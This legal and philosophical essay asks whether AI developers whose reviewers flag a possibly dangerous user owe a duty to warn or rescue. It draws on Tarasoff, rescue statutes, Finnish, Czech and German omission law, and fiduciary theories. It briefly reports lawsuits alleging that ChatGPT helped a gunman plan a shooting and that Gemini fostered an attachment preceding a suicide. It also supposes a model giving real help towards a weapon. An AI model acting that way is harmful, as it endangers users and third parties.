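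Courts are already hearing versions of this dispute. A widow suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

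### Does promising to monitor begin a rescue?

Justice Lacourcière had a second reason for finding that MacLaren owed a duty. Whoever takes control of a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care and must not abandon the person in danger. One justification for this rule is that other people may hold back when they see someone already helping.

A plaintiff would have difficulty arguing that developers with published monitoring policies have taken control in this way. OpenAI, for example, tells the public that it looks for misuse and sometimes notifies the police. Under section 324A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, the usual American test for carelessness in protecting a third person, the plaintiff must show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that the harm happened because somebody relied on the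 defendant.

When a reviewer ignores a flag, an attack is usually no more likely than it would have been without monitoring. Nobody else had a duty to read the conversations. Few victims will have read the developer's policy, and fewer still will have relied on it by acting differently. A general promise to monitor therefore probably does not count as starting a rescue.

A specific promise is different because someone may rely on it. Suppose again that the user's sister writes to say that her brother is growing something lethal in the garage. If the developer replies that its safety team is dealing with it, and so she doesn't call the police, she has relied on the developer and the neighbours may be worse off. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), an American appeals court allowed a claim to proceed on a similar basis. A Yahoo employee had promised to arrange the removal of fake profiles posted by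 a woman's former boyfriend, but Yahoo left them up. The woman's claim rested on the promise made to her, not on a general duty to police the site. Developers can limit this risk by being careful about what they tell people who write in.

### Special relationships

A special relationship can be with the potential victim or with the dangerous person. Carriers have the first kind with their passengers, and employers have it with their employees. A hospital has the second kind with a patient whose behaviour it must control for other people's safety.

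A commercial relationship can be enough to create a duty. In *Menow v. Jordan House*, the staff of an Ontario hotel served a regular customer for five hours, although they could see that he was getting drunk, and then put him out near a busy highway. A car hit him. The courts held the hotel and the customer equally responsible. The hotel had profited from making him helpless, and its staff knew him and his habits. Binchy stresses that the decision did not make taverns liable for every drunk customer. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada held that commercial hosts also owe a duty to other road users whom a drunk customer might injure, which makes the analogy with an AI developer closer. A developer also earns money from its customers and may be able to see when one is becoming dangerous. But a subscription to an AI model does not make a customer dangerous in the predictable way that drink makes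 a driver dangerous.

### The Tarasoff case

The most important precedent for developers concerns a therapist. On 20 August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Dr Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore consulted two colleagues, decided that Poddar needed confinement, and asked the campus police for help, orally and then by letter. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Dr Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered the destruction of the copies and Moore's notes, and directed that nobody take steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents before Poddar killed her on 27 October.

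Those are the facts as her parents alleged them, and the trial court dismissed their claim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California revived it against the therapists and the university. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The therapists' relationship with the patient was enough to create the duty, although they had no relationship with Tarasoff herself.

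The therapists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It reasoned that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary ones. It also put public safety ahead of confidentiality, writing that the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

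The ruling left only the therapists' failure to warn at issue, because as state employees they had statutory immunity for the decision not to confine Poddar. The police owed Tarasoff no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they had heard about the threat and had held him in custody. That is more knowledge and control than a developer usually has, so a plaintiff suing a developer cannot rely on knowledge alone.

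Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted violence. He would have dropped the majority's words about what they should have predicted, which he thought would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Applied to AI developers, Mosk's rule would cover a company whose reviewers had concluded that a user was dangerous. The majority's rule could also cover a company whose reviewers should have concluded this, if a court could find a professional standard to judge them by.

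Justice Clark dissented in full. He argued that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that therapists who feared lawsuits would warn about or confine too many harmless people. He expected violence to increase overall, and researchers have since tried to test that prediction.

### Obliged in some states, free in others

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under its statute, a therapist is liable for failing to protect people from a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This rule is closer to Mosk's position than to the majority's. A 2013 amendment replaced the duty to "warn and protect" with a duty to "protect". A therapist can satisfy that duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

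Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) counts 29 states that oblige therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that only permit them to, and four that have recognised neither a duty nor a permission. In a state with a duty, a therapist who hears a qualifying threat and does nothing can be liable to the victim's family. In a state that only permits disclosure, a therapist can break confidence without penalty, or keep treating the patient and tell nobody. Legislators could choose either approach for AI developers, and American law already applies both to therapists.

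Courts also disagree about unnamed victims. In 1980 California's highest court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender. He had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and after his release he killed one. The court would not require warnings about a general threat to a large group. In the same year a federal court in Nebraska allowed a claim over a psychiatric patient who had fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub, although he had never identified a target. That court required only that the danger to people in general be foreseeable.

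The user in the worked case has not made a threat or identified a victim. A California therapist whom this user asked the same questions would probably have no duty to protect anyone. It would be odd for a court to demand more from a developer, which knows the user less well, unless the developer had some responsibility that the therapist lacked, such as having supplied the answers.

### Lior's narrow duty

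Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes extending the Tarasoff principle to AI companies. Her central idea is that someone with special knowledge of a serious threat, and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it, may have to act. A developer can learn things from private conversations that nobody else knows, and it can restrict the account or alert someone. Lior would require a human-reviewed flag as the trigger and suggests limiting the duty at first to the most serious and credible threats.

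One advantage, according to Lior, is that courts could use ordinary negligence law, asking whether the company knew enough to act and whether it acted reasonably. They could put off the harder question of whether a chatbot is a "product" with a defective design, which involves technical evidence about systems whose workings are hard to explain.

Lior concedes several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and content moderators are not clinicians. A therapist sees dozens of patients while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, so even a low error rate would expose many harmless people to suspension or a police visit. Many conversations identify no victim, so it is unclear whom the company should warn. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a warning is enough or the company must do something more intrusive. A broad duty could encourage surveillance that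 governments might exploit. If companies stopped monitoring to escape the duty, she expects courts would reject this as wilful blindness. She also admits that human review has proved hard to sustain in other fields.

The argument is weakest on the relationship between the company and the user. The weaker confidentiality rules for AI companies remove an objection to the duty, but they are not a reason to impose one. In Tarasoff, the reason was the therapist's involvement in the patient's care. Most users have no comparable relationship with a developer, though someone who confides in a chatbot every night about wanting to hurt people may come closer.

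Lior's own example is the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025 after what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Lior thinks this could support a claim, but her narrow duty would not have arisen if no employee reviewed the automatic flags. Dropping the requirement of review would cover such cases but also produce many more false positives, meaning flags or referrals that concern harmless users.

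The worked case satisfies the trigger, because a system flagged the conversations and a person read them, but it may lack a credible threat. Lior's proposal specifies when a developer must start to take responsibility, but not how sure the reviewer must be before calling the police. Courts will have opportunities to decide that question. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than fifty consumer-harm suits, including thirty new ones over Tumbler Ridge (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

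### Duties created by statute

Legislatures can impose a duty to rescue even where the courts have not found a relationship that creates one. In 1913 an Ontario court held that a steamship company had no legal duty to save a sailor who had fallen overboard through his own carelessness. Canada's parliament later required ships' masters to help anyone they found at sea in danger of being lost, including enemy nationals in wartime.

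A few American states have general rescue laws. Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, if they can do so safely and without neglecting important duties to others. The maximum fine is $100. Minnesota and Rhode Island impose a similar duty on people at the scene of an emergency, and in Minnesota calling the police or an ambulance can be enough. A reviewer at a computer is not at the scene of an emergency, and in the worked case no identifiable person is yet exposed to harm.

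Reporting laws come closer to covering the reviewer. The common law offence of misprision of felony punished people who concealed a serious crime they knew about. England abolished it in 1967. The American federal version survives, but courts require an active step to hide the crime, not just silence. Ohio punishes people who knowingly fail to report a felony that someone has committed or is committing. That law could apply if the reviewer knew that the user had begun making a weapon, but it does not cover a suspicion about future plans.

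The United Kingdom has a much stronger duty to report. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, which Parliament added in 2001, makes it an offence for a person not to tell the police, as soon as reasonably practicable, information that they know or believe might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism, or to catch or convict someone involved in one. A reasonable excuse is a defence. The maximum sentence has been ten years in prison since 2019. Unlike Finland's non-reporting offence, section 38B applies even if the attack is not imminent or never takes place, and it does not exempt close relatives. In 2008 an English jury convicted the wife of one of the men who had tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005 under the section.

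A reviewer in London would have more reason to worry than one in California. The word "might" sets a low threshold for how useful the information must be, and a reviewer who seriously suspects an attack may struggle to deny believing that the file could help the police. Commercial confidentiality would be a doubtful excuse for silence. But British law defines terrorism partly by its purpose, which must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and the user in the worked case has never explained what the questions are for. Section 38B would become a serious legal risk for a reviewer who stayed silent if the user added a political manifesto, but it probably would not apply if the user revealed a plan to poison a former employer out of spite.

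## Is failing to rescue a wrong that the law should punish?

Under British terrorism law, whether a reviewer may stay silent can depend on whether the user hates a government or a former employer. That distinction is hard to defend or criticize without first deciding whether staying silent is a wrong at all. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for more than a century, nearly always with one bystander and one drowning stranger in mind.

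### The rope on the bridge

In a 1908 lecture, James Barr Ames, the dean of Harvard Law School, asked his audience to imagine crossing a bridge, with a rope nearby, when a man falls into the water and cries for help. The law at the time allowed the person on the bridge to walk on. *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue* recounts that Ames saw no good reason for this, because he thought that law exists to serve the reasonable needs of society and that people would prefer a different rule. He proposed that someone who could save another person from impending death or great bodily harm with little or no inconvenience, and whose failure to act results in that harm, should face criminal punishment and pay compensation.

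The reviewer could make a phone call with little inconvenience. But Ames's rule also requires impending harm, and the reviewer has no evidence of any.

Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, worked out the philosophy that Ames had left implicit. He defended only a duty of "easy rescue", which arises when one person is in an emergency that another can end without significant sacrifice. He argued that two rival schools of ethics support this duty.

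For utilitarians, who judge rules by their effect on total happiness, the usual problem with compulsory help is that people come to rely on it and stop providing for themselves. Emergencies are an exception, since no sensible person would risk drowning just because the law requires bystanders to throw a rope. The other argument, which follows Kant, is that anyone who claims a moral right to pursue their own projects needs life and health to do so, and cannot consistently deny the same to others. The rescuer has projects too, so the duty doesn't require them to put themselves in danger or ruin their own life.

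Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of criminal law, challenged a different assumption in *Harm to Others* (1984). Defenders of the common law often say that a bystander who walks on merely withholds a benefit and leaves the victim no worse off. Feinberg replied that this depends on the baseline. Throwing a rope to a drowning man benefits him compared with letting him drown, but only restores what he had compared with his ordinary life a minute earlier. On this view, failing to throw the rope can be a harm, and the state can punish it for the same reason it punishes other harms, without claiming a power to enforce kindness.

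Feinberg's baseline fits the people whom a biological attack would kill, since a referral would only preserve the lives they already have. It is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for the loss. The river or the attacker also puts the victim below the baseline, and bystanders can still ask why they should share the blame.

### Epstein's objection

Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known answer to this question in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973). In his theory, people are legally responsible only for harm they cause, even if they were not careless. He accepted that refusing to help can be outrageous, but he didn't think a legal system was outrageous for leaving it unpunished, because common morality distinguishes between what we may force people to do and what they should do from good motives.

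Epstein's more troubling argument was that a duty of easy rescue has no stopping point. If the law compels people to save a life when they easily can, it should also compel them to give to charity whenever someone will almost certainly die without the gift, and a rich person would owe more than a poor one. Expense would not excuse a refusal to rescue, because the victim could offer to repay it. The rescuer would then have to sell their services at a price they had never agreed to, and Epstein saw no way to keep similar demands out of the rest of private life.

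Weinrib thought this the most powerful objection to a duty and answered it in two ways. He first pointed out that contract law already denies the bystander any freedom to bargain. In the 1850s, the US Supreme Court refused in *Post v. Jones* to uphold a deal that rescuers had imposed on whalers marooned in the Arctic. If a court would not let the person on the bridge sell the rope for everything the drowning man owns, a duty to throw it takes away no commercial liberty that the law values. This reasoning does not extend to a duty to give money to the poor, because people trade money legitimately and a welfare system can collect and distribute it more fairly than a judge.

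Weinrib's other answer was that when there is an emergency and an easy way to end it, it is clear who owes help and to whom. Millions of people could feed a starving stranger, but perhaps only one is close enough to throw a rope to a drowning one. If fifty people watched from the bank, Weinrib would let the victim recover damages once and have the fifty share the cost.

### Could a duty reduce the number of rescues?

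Even if refusing to help is wrong, a law against it might leave more people dead. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, explained how, using an economic model of people who choose between a hazardous activity, where they may meet someone in trouble, and a safe one, where they will not. With a beach as the hazardous activity, the reasoning runs like this:

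1. The law makes a beachgoer liable for a victim's loss unless the beachgoer makes every rescue effort that is worth its cost.
2. People who are already on the beach and would have done too little now do enough, because the effort costs them less than the liability.
3. The duty therefore works like a tax on going to the beach. It weighs most on people who care little about strangers, and it grows with the chance of meeting a victim.
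4. Some potential rescuers go elsewhere, especially if they have somewhere nearly as pleasant to go.
5. Those who remain are more likely to be the one who has to act, so even some generous people leave.

A victim's chance of rescue is the chance that someone finds them multiplied by the chance that the finder helps. A duty to rescue makes finders more likely to help, but it also makes victims less likely to be found, because some potential rescuers stay away. Suppose that without a duty someone finds 90% of victims and helps 80% of those, so that 72% get help. If a duty raises the rate of helping to 95% but lowers the share of victims found to 80%, then 76% get help. If the share found drops to 70%, only about 67% do. Landes and Posner concluded only that the common law's refusal to impose a duty may be efficient, and did not claim to know which effect is larger.

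They also thought a duty could displace generosity. Some people help partly to show others that they are generous, and they can't prove this if the law would have punished them for not helping. Scordato's *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue* lists this discounting of altruism and worse rescues among the drawbacks of a duty.

The general idea has some experimental support. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents had apparently started to treat lateness as something they could buy. But a small fine for lateness is very different from a criminal penalty for letting someone die, which few people would regard as a price.

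### Hyman's count of rescues and refusals

The law professor David Hyman complained in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009) that everyone in this debate had assumed refusals to help were common enough to need a remedy. He had tried to count them in his own study, *Rescue Without Law* (2006), using reports of refusals in the United States from the media and other sources. He gathered data on rescues from the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about twenty other organisations that give awards to rescuers.

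Hyman found an average of 1.7 refusals to rescue a year in the United States, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*. He also found an average of 263 rescues a year that put the rescuer at risk and 1,003 that did not. That is about 740 rescues for each refusal, and a later article, *The Case for a Duty to Report*, puts the ratio above 800. About 100 people died each year while trying to save someone else, six times as many as had died because of refusals in the previous ten years combined. Hyman concluded that Americans do not need a law to make them help and may already be too willing to do so.

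The ratio does not measure how often bystanders help. Hyman counted a rescue when somebody nominated the rescuer for an award, but a refusal only when somebody noticed it and a reporter or court took an interest. A driver who sees a crash and keeps going usually leaves no record. Hyman also missed many rescues, and nobody knows whether he missed more rescues or more refusals. The study is better evidence that notorious refusals are rare, so a legislature that acts after one is responding to an unusual event.

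Hyman also compared states with and without a duty, but only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota had a general one. These three states have a little over 2% of the American population, so at the national rate they would together have about one documented refusal every 25 years, far too few to show whether their laws change anyone's behaviour.

A duty to rescue could also discourage witnesses from coming forward after the emergency. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, argues that there are at least five kinds of bystander, not just good and bad. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why It's Hard to Punish Bad Samaritans* (2017), he raises a worry about the witness who does nothing at first and regrets it later. If the law required an immediate report, coming forward later would mean confessing to an offence. A reviewer who closed the file on Monday and read about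 an attack on Friday would be in this position. The police could still demand the records, but only if they knew the records existed.

### When the bystander is a company

Epstein's objection that a duty to rescue restricts liberty is much weaker when the bystander is an AI developer. A company has no private life that a duty could interrupt, and legislatures already require companies to keep accounts and test their products. Its employees do have private lives, but those whose job is to read dangerous conversations give up very little freedom by calling the police during working hours.

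The user's liberty is a more serious concern. Weinrib's test covers only the burden on the rescuer, because the person who throws the rope from the bridge is the one who bears the burden of throwing it. A referral takes the developer a few minutes but may subject a harmless student to a police search. A duty modelled on the rope case would therefore need a further condition that accounts for the burden on other people.

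The case for a duty is stronger because the developer is often the only witness. Nobody else has read the three weeks of conversations, so a duty would not unfairly single out one bystander among many. Having only one witness also removes a practical difficulty raised by Landes and Posner, who argued that courts would make expensive mistakes in trying to identify who on a crowded beach could have helped.

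Hyman's optimism about individuals does not apply to companies. Landes and Posner expected firms to be less altruistic than people, at least in competitive markets, because a firm that spends money on strangers has higher costs than a rival that does not. A duty on every developer would remove that disadvantage. Bad publicity also gives developers a selfish reason to act, but only in cases that become public.

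A duty to rescue might drive developers away, as it might drive people from the beach. Landes and Posner considered a shipping company that has to rescue pleasure boats. It might move to quieter routes or another business, depending on how often it met a boat in trouble, what the rescues cost and how its customers reacted to higher prices. Many statutes require drivers to help after an accident, but Landes and Posner thought the effect on driving was probably small because it has no good substitute.

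A developer earns its money from the service, not from rescues, so it is unlikely to give up the business to avoid making some phone calls. It could avoid them less visibly by refusing nearly all questions about pathogens, which would deny answers to the students and researchers who need them, or by looking less hard for misuse.

The argument for a duty is strongest where the model is part of the danger. Weinrib distinguished bystanders from other people by asking whether the risk would have existed without them. He described a Canadian case in which a driver knocked down a traffic sign through no fault of his own and left its metal post stuck in the road. Another driver hit the post the next day and died. The majority decided the case on the ground that nobody could have foreseen such an accident, but a dissenting judge refused to treat the first driver like a passing motorist who had noticed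 the post. A developer whose model has given real help towards a weapon is in the first driver's position.

Objections to a general duty to rescue apply less to a duty on people who caused the danger. Epstein's objection covers only people who did not cause it. Landes and Posner suggested that efficiency might justify requiring someone who innocently caused an emergency to help, because causation identifies who is best placed to end it. Weinrib added that the person's contribution to the danger must be substantial, or a factory worker would owe help to everyone injured by a car he had helped to build.

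### Emergencies every day

Weinrib's reply to Epstein relied on emergencies being exceptional. His rescuer is briefly, and by chance, in a position that few others share, while a large developer is in that position permanently. If its service handled 100 million conversations a day and only one in a million looked like preparation for violence, its reviewers would have 100 new files every day. Making one phone call is easy, but reading 36,500 files a year and judging each well would require a department with a budget and rules about what to read first.

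The principle of easy rescue also applies beyond weapons. The same service will have users who describe the symptoms of a heart attack, say they are about to drive home drunk, or live with a violent partner. They or the people around them may be in danger, and a call might help. A developer that owed easy rescue to everyone would become an emergency service for much of the world, with access to private conversations that no public emergency service has. Epstein's slope looked rather theoretical when the bystander was a man on a bridge who might need the rope once in his life, but a developer would face such cases every day.

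I find this objection convincing against a general duty that judges would develop case by case, but much less so against a narrow statute.

Weinrib thought that people have a duty to help the poor but that courts cannot enforce it, because somebody first has to decide who gives what to whom. Legislatures and public agencies can make those decisions. He also accepted that a public authority needs discretion over its priorities, since it cannot inspect every building at once. A developer with more flags than its reviewers can check has a similar problem.

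A legislature could name the dangers the law covers and say how strong the evidence must be. It would not need a philosophical principle to include biological weapons and leave out drunk driving, just as Finland did not need one to choose the forty or so crimes that its residents must report. Feinberg similarly argued that the law can punish individuals who refuse to help in clear cases and leave people free in doubtful ones, even if nobody can say exactly where the doubtful ones begin.

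In the worked case, the reviewer is worried about a user who may be a student, which is very different from watching a man drown with indifference. Punishing the reviewer for an honest misjudgment would be hard to justify under any of these theories. The employer could be more blameworthy if it had given one person hundreds of files to read in a day, because it would have decided in advance, with no emergency to excuse it, how much other people's safety was worth.

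## Do professionals owe more than laypeople, and is an AI developer one?

Under the proportionality principle, a rescuer's duty grows with ability, so professionals owe more than laypeople. Few people would object to a doctor owing more than an accountant at a road accident. It is harder to say which of the two an AI developer resembles. A company with its own biologists can learn more from three weeks of questions about pathogens than a lone moderator can, and it can do more in response.

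### Finland's Rescue Act

Commentators find the principle in Finland's Rescue Act (379/2011). Section 3 applies to anyone who sees or hears about a fire or other accident that has begun or is imminent, but cannot deal with it at once. That person must warn those in danger, make an emergency call and take rescue action "to the best of their abilities" (*Rescue Act*, Finnish Ministry of the Interior translation, 2011).

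Section 3 does not mention professionals. Commentators infer their stronger duty from those six words, which is a natural reading because a paramedic's best efforts would help more than an accountant's. The translation dates from October 2011, but the many sections that parliament changed in Finlex's *Lag om ändring av räddningslagen* (2018) do not include section 3.

According to Suomi.fi's *What to do in an emergency*, the Finnish government's guidance for residents, someone who cannot put out a fire or give first aid must at least alert others. Almost everyone can meet this minimum duty, so people who are able to do more owe something beyond it.

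Section 3 would suit the reviewer's situation because it applies to someone who has only heard about the danger, even if the accident has not started. But the Act is about fires and accidents, and a planned attack is not obviously either.

Other sections of the Act treat people differently because of their position. Businesses and the owners and occupants of buildings must prepare for emergencies, including any rescue work they could do on their own. Operators of hospitals, care homes and prisons must make sure the people inside could get out. These duties come from running a place where people could be hurt, and they apply even to operators with no rescue skills.

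### Ability and role

The Act thus contains two reasons for expecting more of some people. Under an ability rule, everyone has the same duty, but people who can do more must do more. Under a role rule, a person's position creates a duty that other people do not have.

Rütz (2018) explains in *Arztstrafrecht* that Germany's general offence of failing to help gives doctors no wider duty to act than anyone else, but that their special knowledge raises what they must do once the duty arises. In one of her examples, a doctor refuses a house call because the patient could come to the surgery, and the patient then dies at home. A neighbour who took the same call might have done enough by ringing for an ambulance. However, expertise does not turn every mistake into a crime. The Belgian medical case discussed earlier shows that a careless misdiagnosis is not a culpable failure to help under that country's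 law.

Section 150 of the Czech Criminal Code allows up to two years in prison for anyone who fails to help a person in danger of death or showing signs of serious illness. If the nature of someone's job obliges them to help, the maximum is three years, and a court can ban them from the work instead. The general rule excuses people who could not have helped safely, but the rule for jobs does not, so a job can apparently increase the risk a person has to accept as well as the penalty.

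epravo.cz's *Neposkytnutí pomoci* (2006) sets out the same extra year under the previous code, when the maximum sentence was one year for most people and two for those whose job required them to help. Parlament České republiky's *Zákon, kterým se mění zákon č. 40/2009 Sb., trestní zákoník* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, rewrote much of the current Czech code but did not change section 150.

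### The emergency operator in Plzeň

In *Rozsudek* (2024), the regional court in Plzeň (Krajský soud v Plzni) applied the rule for jobs to someone who, like the reviewer, worked at a distance from the danger. On 13 October 2021 an operator on the region's ambulance line took a call about a man lying in the street with no signs of life. She recorded him as a corpse without asking enough to establish that he was dead and, instead of an ambulance, sent a doctor who examines bodies. The doctor arrived an hour and a half later. Firefighters got there first, and one felt a weak pulse. They tried to revive the man, but an ambulance doctor pronounced him dead an hour after the call.

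The operator argued that he might already have been dead when she took the call, and that a massive heart attack might have killed him whatever she did. The court believed the firefighter about the pulse, and it did not matter whether prompt treatment would have worked. The court upheld her conviction and six-month suspended sentence, but replaced a ban on all health care work with a four-year ban on emergency-line work.

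To decide what the job required, the judges obtained the ambulance service's internal rules, which the lower court had not examined. Operators had to classify a body found outdoors in a town as an unconscious person who was not breathing and, without asking further questions, put the call in the most urgent category. The operator had confirmed with her signature in 2016 that she knew this rule.

Like the operator, a reviewer at an AI developer relies on what someone else has said and follows the employer's procedures. But the man in Plzeň was already dying, and the operator's job was to get help to people like him. Reviewing conversations for breaches of a company's terms is not obviously the same kind of job. The comparison would be closer if a developer hired people specifically to identify dangerous users and report them to the police.

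If other courts used internal rules in the same way, a developer with a strict, detailed referral policy would face a stricter standard in a prosecution than a rival with a vague one. Companies would then have a reason to keep their policies vague, when a legislature would want them to be specific.

### Guarantors

German law has a much more severe rule for people in certain roles. *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 1)* (Hefendehl, 2023) distinguishes offences that consist only of failing to act, such as not helping or not reporting a planned crime, from offences that people usually commit by doing something, such as manslaughter. Anyone able to act can commit the first kind, but only a "guarantor" can commit the second by doing nothing.

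Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, a guarantor is someone legally responsible for preventing a harmful result. A guarantor who fails to prevent it is liable for the result if the failure is equivalent to causing it by an act. A parent who lets a child drown can be guilty of homicide, whereas a stranger who watches faces at most a year in prison for failing to help. Manslaughter normally carries at least five years, though a court may reduce the sentence because the offender only failed to act.

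Section 13 does not say how someone becomes a guarantor. Switzerland's equivalent is more explicit. Article 11 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) lists four sources of the duty, although the list is not complete: a statute, a contract, a group whose members have voluntarily taken on a risk together, and the creation of a risk. German courts have worked out their own limits:

- Belonging to the same group is not enough. The BGH (2007), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, required that the person had taken on the task of protecting someone in need of help.
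- A person can take on responsibility expressly or by implication, but does not become a guarantor merely by having helped someone, according to the BGH (2021).
- On the prevailing view, earlier conduct makes someone a guarantor only if it broke a rule meant to protect the interest now in danger, as *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)* explains.

A developer would not become a guarantor just because it had referred other users in the past. On the prevailing view, a developer that had followed every applicable rule would also not become one just because its model had given some help towards a weapon. That view is narrower than the American principle that even a blameless person who creates a continuing risk must take care to reduce it.

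But a warning to the user may not protect a supplier. *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)* describes a case, reported in 2016, in which a man provided a drug that was poisonous unless diluted and told the user so. The user chose to take it undiluted. The Federal Court of Justice still held the man liable for manslaughter because he did not call for medical help. A developer could not assume that terms of service forbidding weapons work would protect it from liability.

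Guarantor liability is also difficult to prove, because the prosecution has to show that the omitted act would almost certainly have prevented the result. Hefendehl discusses a social worker who learned from a teacher that a pupil had reported continuing sexual abuse by her mother's boyfriend. The social worker only wrote a note for the file. After the summer holidays somebody abused the girl again, and she attempted suicide. The boyfriend turned out not to be the abuser. A court in Düsseldorf acquitted the social worker because any available steps would at most have reduced the danger.

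A reviewer who only wrote a worried note would have a similar defence, because police who received the file might have visited the user, heard a plausible story about a university course, and left. The general offence of failing to help avoids this problem, as the Essen bank case showed.

### Is a developer a professional?

A developer resembles a professional in some respects that matter for an ability rule, and differs in others that matter for a role rule.

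Some leading developers employ pathogen specialists who can tell whether a series of questions makes sense as legitimate laboratory work. But even a specialist who understands the biology perfectly may not know whether the user intends to hurt anyone.

AI developers most resemble professionals in their access to facts. Like a doctor after a consultation, a developer is often the only one who knows the facts. It can also compare a user's conversations with what its other users ask, which no outside expert could do.

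**Control.** The developer can stop the model's answers in seconds, but it does not control the user's laboratory, materials or existing knowledge. It therefore has much less power to end the danger than a surgeon has to stop a bleed.

The main expense is assessing misuse competently, which requires staff the developer may not have. A rule that bases the duty on ability requires people to use the skill they have but not to acquire any, so a developer that hired no biologists would owe less than one that did. A rule based on role can close this gap. Doing their best doesn't excuse an incompetent surgeon, because surgeons are supposed to be competent before they operate.

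People rely on doctors partly because the state decides who may practise. A profession normally has required training, a code of conduct and a body that can expel members, and a court can ask what a competent member would have done. AI developers have no common licence. The public may expect them not to help people make weapons, but that is a smaller demand than finding and stopping anyone who tries.

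Developers also lack three things that make it reasonable to expect more of professionals. They do not have the relationship of care behind the Tarasoff decision. They have no power to search a flat, question a supervisor or find out what someone has bought. And their reviewers may never have trained in threat assessment, which means judging whether a person is moving towards violence.

A developer has no investigative powers, which is a reason to expect it to pass on what it knows but not to find out the truth. Its reviewers' lack of training is a reason to judge them leniently, but it excuses the company less, because the company decides whom to hire and how to train them.

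An ability rule therefore fits developers better than any existing professional role does. A legislature could still create a role for them, as Finland did for people who run buildings, on the grounds that developers control the service.

### Developers as fiduciaries

Some scholars reach a similar result by treating developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary is a person or company, such as a trustee, that exercises judgment over someone else's important interests and must put those interests first. Benjamin Lange of LMU Munich applies the idea to AI in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. He points to the developer's control over the assistant, the user's inability to check how the developer uses that control, and the reliance that builds up over time.

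These features alone do not make a developer a fiduciary. Lange argues that a developer becomes one by undertaking to act for the user, which it can do by offering an assistant designed to present itself as attentive and concerned. A companion chatbot is the clearest case. A general assistant could also qualify if someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details, but it might not if they have only asked it questions about microbiology for three weeks.

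A fiduciary owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange derives an obligation to detect harm from the duty of care, which would also solve the problem of the developer that hires no experts. But Lange notes that this obligation also gives developers power over users, because developers can meet it only by observing users more closely.

In the worked case, the difficulty is that a fiduciary developer owes these duties to the user. Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests, or those of third parties such as the possible victims of an attack, ahead of the user's. Taken alone, fiduciary status is therefore a reason not to send the user's conversations to the police. Therapists owe their patients loyalty too, which is why the Tarasoff duty had to be an exception. Candour would at least require a developer to explain in advance when it makes referrals.

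The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online service providers should be "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such companies have a conflict of interest built into their business, that the duties would be hard to enforce for so many users, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these objections by covering only extended relationships and recommending changes inside companies, such as independent reviews, instead of lawsuits. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it still does little for strangers.

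In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes holding developers liable for public harm and systemic risks without relying on their professional status. He would use corporate governance rules and strict liability offences, which require no guilty intent. His main subject is AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, so the proposal fits the worked case only loosely. A strict liability offence would also punish an honest misjudgment harshly.

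*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine how an AI system works and treat its safety design as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. Courts would then trace responsibility among the developer, anyone who modified the model, the company that deployed it and the user. In the worked case, a court could ask whether the safeguards had stopped the dangerous answers and whether a flag reached someone able to understand it, without deciding whether the developer belonged to a profession. This approach works better for the developer's role in supplying answers than for its failure to call the police, because that failure happens outside the AI system.

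### Four actors and the same user

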